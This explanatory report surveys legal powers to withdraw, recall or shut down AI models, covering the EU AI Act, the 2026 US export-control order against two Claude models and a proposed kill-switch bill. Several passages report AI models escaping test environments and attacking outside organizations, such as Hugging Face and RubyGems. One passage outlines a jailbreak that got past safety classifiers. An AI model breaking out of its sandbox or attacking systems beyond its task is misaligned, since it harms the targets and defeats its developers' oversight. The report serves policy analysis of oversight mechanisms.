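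The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. That stopped new installations, but existing users could keep the app, and according to news reports at the time, the website still worked from Italy. The Garante could declare the processing unlawful, but it had few ways to make a company with no office or staff in Italy comply.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a narrower approach. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in the country, and the company agreed to do so without a binding order, starting on the evening of February 15, 2025. Existing users could still use the app, and anyone could use the website, though the commission advised people not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on April 28, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

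Neither measure affected DeepSeek's model, which was open-weight. A programmer in Rome or Seoul could run a copy, or use one hosted by another company, without sending any data to DeepSeek. This was reasonable for a privacy regulator concerned about data reaching China, but if the model itself had been dangerous, removing an app from a store would have done almost nothing to reduce the danger.

### Withdrawing and recalling an AI system

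The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI largely as a product. Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall also covers systems that customers already have. It means having the system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Only a recall would reach copies installed on a customer's own computers.

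The Act and its implementing rules contain four powers to halt a system or model:

| Power | Who acts | What the authority must find | Time allowed to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 79 | National authority | A system that may present a risk breaks the Act's rules | The authority decides, up to 15 working days |
| Article 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | The authority decides, with no stated maximum |
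| Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No stated limit |
| Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | No stated limit |

Articles 79 and 82 apply to AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check products on sale, enforce them. The European Commission's *Article 79* page gives the procedure:

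1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A shorter limit in another EU product law takes precedence.
3. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority takes provisional measures itself. It can restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.
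4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For a practice that the Act prohibits outright, this period is 30 days.

The company has at most 15 working days to comply, but this limit does not cover the evaluation, which could last for months. The authority can set a much shorter period for compliance, and should do so for a dangerous system. But Article 79 does not let it skip the evaluation, so the article is poorly suited to an incident that unfolds in hours.

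Article 79 is also less useful at present than its wording suggests. An authority that notifies the others of non-compliance must identify its type: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, a shortcoming in technical standards, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules (Future of Life Institute, *Article 79*). The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026), has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Until then, an authority will mostly have to rely on a prohibited practice or a transparency breach.

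An AI system can meet every legal requirement and still harm people, just as the Boeing 737 MAX held a valid certificate when the FAA grounded it. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds such a risk in a compliant high-risk system must require the company to remove the risk. The article does not mention withdrawal or recall. An authority could presumably require the company to take the system off the market if nothing less would remove the risk, but it would have to justify that step to the Commission, which reviews every such measure.

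### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The Commission supervises their providers directly, through its AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

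- steps to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Oddly, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting a mitigation measure such as better monitoring, but not before requesting a recall. The general principle of proportionality in EU law would still require a good reason for choosing the most drastic option. Even so, a provider could argue that the Commission had requested a withdrawal because it had not done the evaluation needed to request something milder.

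The meaning of "recall" is also less certain here, because Article 3 defines the term for an AI system, while Article 93 applies it to a model. For a hosted model, the difference hardly matters because the provider can disable access, but a recall could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot insist on one to delay a request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the procedure to EU competition cases, in which companies often offer changes to end an investigation without a finding against them.

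In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which these are not enough. Starting with dialogue is sensible for a disagreement about documentation, but it could waste valuable time if a model were causing harm.

### Whether a "request" is binding

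Article 93 gives the Commission power to "request" a withdrawal, and in ordinary English a request can be refused. The same article uses firmer language elsewhere, allowing the Commission to make commitments binding "by decision". The Commission's own account of its powers similarly refers to "requiring" risk mitigation but "requesting" a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or denies access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for those two offences, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

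A request is effectively an order if a company can be fined for ignoring it. Christoph reads it this way too, and calculates that a fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. By contrast, SOP 303, the American procedure for cutting mobile service, imposes no penalty on an operator that declines.

However, the model can stay online while the Commission prepares a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission also has no permit it can suspend, whereas California could make every driverless Cruise trip unlawful by suspending one.

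The law is also unclear about the penalties for a provider that keeps refusing to comply. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, without stating when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. The final implementing regulation sets time limits for collecting these payments but also omits those details. A company might therefore weigh a single fine against the revenue from keeping its model on sale.

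### Urgent interim measures

The European Commission gave itself a faster option in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules dated July 20, 2026. The rules entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model, including measures that prevent a model from being made available on the market. The Commission must act by formal decision and before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence appears, before a full investigation, to show a breach.

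This is the closest EU equivalent to the FAA's emergency order. It uses a strong verb, "order", and the Commission could meet its trigger within days. But Article 5(3) omits much of what a complete halt order needs. It sets no maximum duration, does not itself give the provider a hearing before or after the order, and does not say how the order ends. General EU law would fill some of these gaps, since a company can challenge a binding decision in court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

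The third condition may cause trouble because, once the Commission opens formal proceedings, the wording of Article 5(3) no longer allows a new interim order about the same conduct. An investigation of a complex model can take months, and the worst evidence may emerge halfway through. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called the restriction "an arbitrary constraint" when commenting on the draft, but the Commission kept it in the final text. After opening proceedings, the Commission could still request a withdrawal under Article 93, but it would have to rely on a fine to enforce the request.

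Uuk also wanted the regulation to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market, but the final text does not do so expressly. The omission is probably harmless for hosted models, because the Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use, and a provider that hosts a model supplies it continuously. It matters more for models that customers have already downloaded.

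### Whether the Commission could create this power

Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so it is fair to ask where the Commission gets the power to order them. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can fill in a law's details but cannot add to it. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that such an act must be necessary or appropriate for implementing the law "without supplementing or amending it".

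The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as its basis. Article 92(6) concerns the evaluation of models, and Article 101(6) requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that keeps a product off the market is hard to describe as a safeguard for the company, and it comes before the proceedings that Article 101(6) covers. The regulation does not cite Article 93 as a basis and mentions it by number only in the rules on reopening closed proceedings.

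Comparable EU laws also weaken the Commission's position. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has an article on interim measures. It uses nearly the same words, including "serious damage" and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, and limits each order to a specified period. EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act also put this power in the main text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported that officials drew on precedents when preparing the AI regulation. In those precedents, however, the legislature had granted the power, so a court could infer that its absence from the AI Act was deliberate.

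The Commission's best defence of Article 5(3) is that it adds nothing new. Article 93 already allows the Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn at any time, without an evaluation. On this view, the regulation only sets a procedure for urgent cases, and it narrows the power by requiring signs of an infringement. The introduction to the regulation supports this reading, since it refers to the Commission's ability to "request measures" before opening proceedings and never mentions interim measures separately.

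This defence would also allow the Commission to fine those who disobey an interim order. Article 101 lists the conduct that can lead to a fine, and disobeying an interim order is not on the list, but the omission doesn't matter if the order is an urgent form of an Article 93 request, because disobeying such a request is punishable. If the order is a separate power, its legal basis is doubtful and no fine clearly applies. The Commission would therefore be wise to cite Article 93 in any interim order it makes. No court has yet ruled on the question.

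The draft that the Commission published in March 2026 already contained this power, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). That draft gave providers 14 days to answer preliminary findings, a week less than the final version gives.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. By the end of the month, the AI Office had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, according to Cornelißen. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

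Several incidents soon made the requests look modest. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a required report on the RubyGems attack.

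On September 11, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission did not follow this warning with an order.

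The AI Office later sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of October 14. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, it could no longer issue an interim order over the same conduct, on a literal reading of Article 5(3).

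There is no public record of the Commission using Article 93 or Article 5(3) to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This may be partly for legal reasons, since the incidents happened during testing. A company cannot withdraw a model it has never placed on the market, and the Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission takes a broader view, maintaining that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement.

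Both positions can be right, because the duty to manage risk may cover a model in testing even though it has not been released and so cannot be withdrawn. In that case the Commission would need measures aimed at the test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider had fixed the safety problems. This would have addressed the summer's incidents more directly than a recall. Pandit also warned that a provider could shut down one model and continue with another, which is a weakness of any order that names a single model.

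Staffing may limit the Commission as well. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. A *prima facie* finding requires less evidence than a full investigation, but it still requires staff who understand the model.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea and Vietnam have also put suspension powers into general AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, lets the science minister investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a large AI developer. Because the order depends on a violation of the Act, the law has no counterpart to the EU's Article 82, which covers systems that comply but are still dangerous. Vietnam's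 Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 1, 2026, bases suspension on serious incidents instead. After one, developers and providers must act quickly to repair, suspend or withdraw the system and must notify the authorities, who can require a suspension, a withdrawal or a new assessment if necessary.

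## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The United States had no comparable AI law in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Its order left users worldwide without one of them, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. The two sides settled the matter in private, and the department did not publish the standard it had applied.

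### The reported jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic protected it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

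A "jailbreak" is a technique for getting around such safeguards. Although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, it told administration officials on the evening of June 11 that its researchers had found one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient.

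The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who defended the order, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

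Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These tests are the most specific public evidence on the question, though they come from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. But a harmless demonstration can reveal a weak safeguard, and officials may have worried more about what else a skilled attacker could get from the underlying model than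 about the flaws Fable 5 found.

### What officials asked for before the letter

Both sides agree that on June 12, before sending a formal order, officials asked Anthropic to act, and that the company kept its models online. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and officials including the treasury and commerce secretaries. In that report, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

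A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

The timelines in these accounts are compatible, since hours of calls could have included one that set a 90-minute deadline. The accounts conflict over whether Anthropic had enough information to judge the request. The company said that by that evening it had still received only verbal evidence. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pause access.

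### From the letter to the cut-off

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

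Several records show what happened next. Anthropic gave the time it received the letter. Two pages on monitoring sites, Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), reproduce the notices that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted. Simon Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The table shows all times converted to Eastern.

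| Time on June 12 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts "We've suspended access" on its status page | Pulsetic |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 | Willison |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| 9:58 p.m. | The script gets its last answer | Willison |
| 9:59 p.m. | The script's next request fails | Willison |

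Willison therefore lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter. His script ran so often that the time is accurate to about a minute for his account. He was testing the API, which other software uses to send requests to the model. Other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., which fits his log.

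Willison still had access more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension, so the announcement did not show that the model had stopped for everyone. Under the Commerce Department's reading of export law, every answer that reached a foreign national during the delay was an unlicensed export.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals cut off everyone

Under the export rules, "foreign national" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever that person is. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check in real time whether a user was a foreign national. Blocking users by location, as OpenAI had done in Italy, would not have worked, because the order covered a Canadian student in Chicago but not an American tourist in Rome.

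Business customers made the order harder to apply precisely. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the restriction extended beyond people who log in to Claude. It could also apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that automatically sends requests to the model. If an agent at an American bank called Fable 5 on behalf of a foreign employee, the bank might have made an export. Anthropic would have seen that the request came from the bank's account, but not who had prompted it. To apply the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed its customers to track the nationality of the person behind each automated request.

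The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that restricting them could keep the company's researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic chose to disable both models for all customers, including the Americans whom the letter allowed it to serve. According to its source, officials had demanded nearly the same thing at 1 p.m. The government may not have had the legal power to order a complete shutdown, but its restriction had the same effect because the company could not apply it selectively.

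### Cloud services and rerouted agents

Anthropic had to stop the models on other companies' machines as well as its own. AWS offered Fable 5 through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operated, and through Amazon Bedrock, which runs models within Amazon's own infrastructure (AWS, 2026). The order bound Anthropic, but the company depended on AWS to carry it out on Bedrock, so it asked AWS to revoke access there "for all users in all regions".

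GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant that day (GitHub, 2026). Copilot users could still choose other Claude models because the order named only two.

Willison's last request also returned an error message recommending one of those other models: "Please use Opus 4.8." Some software companies had already automated that kind of substitution. Cosmic sells a system for managing website content in which AI agents can do some of the work. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, reported that Cosmic disabled Fable 5 and switched every agent and workflow using it to Opus 4.8, with "zero downtime". Customers did not have to do anything, but when Fable 5 returned, their agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless someone switched them back.

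At the web hosting company Netlify, requests to Fable 5 failed. Netlify acknowledged the problem at 4:25 a.m. the next day, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Two customers with similar agents could therefore have had opposite experiences, depending on which company's software connected them to the model.

Cosmic's substitution was consistent with the order. If the danger lay in capabilities that only the Mythos-class models had, moving the agents to a weaker model removed that danger. But if an agent had been stealing data or attacking a website, it would have kept running on the substitute model. An order aimed at an agent's conduct has to cover its fallback model too.

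Suddenly moving traffic to one replacement model can also strain that model. A status log copied by IsDown (2026) shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's cut-off. The log lists no cause, and Anthropic's models had similar errors on most days that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any of their systems still pointed to the suspended models, including through alternative names and fallback settings. It also advised them to record when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one.

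### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

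Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyzed its legal basis. The letter cited a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

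Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when a foreign user types a question and receives an answer. The export rules can apply even when no goods cross a border. If an American engineer gives a foreign colleague in Texas the plans for a controlled device, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Giving someone a model's weights would probably count as a release, but Fable 5's users received only answers.

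BIS's past practice also favors Anthropic. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a 2016 rule, BIS added that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

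The government has two possible replies. The first is that a competitor could use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. With enough access, the competitor could copy much of the model's ability without obtaining its weights. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing an answer one.

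Rozenshtein suggests the second reply, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This argument is stronger because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on particular dangerous outputs, and the letter restricted all use of both models, including requests for help with a poem.

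The letter's worldwide scope is another weakness. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a defined list of countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals except U.S. permanent residents. Mayer Brown called this "without precedent". Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. That seems fair for the weights, but applying the framework to ordinary use of a hosted model is much harder to defend.

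Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the order.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order, and daily talks followed. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department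 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, Fable 5's users receive a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier may not have kept much useful information from an attacker, although it addressed the government's specific complaint.

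Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments he cited. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releases of current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of these two models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the license requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

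Anthropic published a longer set of promises the same day. It would give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

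Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to restore the cloud versions as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock the same day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations, even though the license requirement had ended. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes this limit as part of the settlement, so a private agreement had replaced part of the formal order.

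Secondary records can be misleading about when service was restored. Netlify marked its Fable 5 incident "resolved" on June 15, more than two weeks before Anthropic brought the model back.

### The dispute over the missing standard

Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick on June 18 what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contained twelve questions, including whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. The settlement did not publicly answer them. By contrast, when the FAA returned the 737 MAX to service, it specified a repair that every airline could read. Another AI developer cannot tell from the Fable 5 case whether blocking 99 percent of attempts was enough, or whether the promises to the government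 mattered more.

Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argued that the government should have followed the usual practice for software flaws by disclosing the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, setting a deadline for a repair and escalating only if the repair failed. She took the later approval of selected Mythos 5 users as proof that narrower measures were available. That is persuasive for Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners had been using, but less so for Fable 5, a public product with no comparable list of trusted users.

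SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than 100 security specialists also asked the government to lift the order, in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that defenders need capable models to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Defense One (2026) reported that they wanted future enforcement to be transparent and to give companies time to fix a problem. The shutdown also affected people outside security work. Maldonado cites British lawmakers who noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

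Some critics suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, and an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. That would explain why only Anthropic received a letter, but the government has not published the comparison.

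The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the government had resolved its concerns in just two weeks. Speed is the best argument for this kind of letter. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, a lengthy review would have left Fable 5 available to attackers. That argument is weaker for the 18 days the controls stayed in force, because officials had time to publish at least a summary of their evidence.

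The Atlantic Council analysis proposed that the government make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing any such order and notify congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it on new evidence. This shutdown ended in less than 30 days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have contested it. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

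Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Critics said the Fable 5 order amounted to licensing anyway. OpenAI had received no public order, but on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. In July, when asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

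## United States proposals for a shutdown power

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no law designed for taking a dangerous AI model offline, so it used export controls. Less than six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a dedicated shutdown power. Anthropic later circulated its own draft, and California published plans for a state version. The proposals differ on whether harm must already have happened, how serious it must be, and whether an official or a judge should decide. None had become law by early December.

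### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July, the AI platform Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had used two of its models. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

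Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". This matters for the legal analysis because it means OpenAI had asked for an attack, though not this particular one.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so the sponsors may have settled the wording before they knew what OpenAI's models had done. That would help explain why the bill is so poorly suited to the breach.

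### Which companies the bill would cover

The bill would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The bill would apply to a company that offers an AI system through a hosted service or a programming interface, if the system and the company each exceed a financial threshold.

To qualify, a system must have been developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Using market prices prevents a company from avoiding the law by running its own computers at lower cost. But computation will cost less as hardware improves, so a system built in two years might not qualify even if it equals one that qualifies today. Stock exchanges had a similar problem with their first circuit breakers, which were triggered by a fixed drop in points even as the market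 rose. The bill would require CISA to update its definitions every year, which should help.

The company, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. This wording could exclude the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue from that model in 2025. On a literal reading, Anthropic would not have been a covered company for Fable 5 that summer, however much it earned from older models. A court might read "technology" to mean a company's whole family of models, and CISA could settle the point in its rules. It would be safer for Congress to measure a company's total AI revenue.

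The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as currently written also leaves out open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because people can download and change them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). CISA would have to consider how companies distribute model weights when it updates the definitions, but a wider definition would not give a company control over copies on other people's machines.

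### The means of stopping a model

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut down the system.

A separate capability to stop inference is useful because ending users' access would not necessarily stop a model that the company also uses internally. The bill does not define "shut down", and CISA would need to explain what that term adds to the first two items. Suspending a single account is the most precise of the four, but it works only if the company knows which accounts are causing the trouble.

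When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. A company could slow the model's output, reduce the computing power available to it, or disable a single capability, such as running code. It could also move customers' operations to a backup system or an earlier version before suspending the model or shutting it down. CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

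The term "deployment corrections" comes from the title of a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams. The bill does not cite the paper, so the connection is inferred from the shared term and idea. Both treat shutdown as one of several measures that a company should prepare in advance. The bill would let a regulator make some of the paper's advice to developers compulsory.

However, the bill requires CISA only to "consider" the graduated measures, so the agency could require nothing beyond the four basic capabilities. If the secretary later ordered a company to disable only its model's hacking abilities, the company might have no way to do so and would have to take the whole model offline. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

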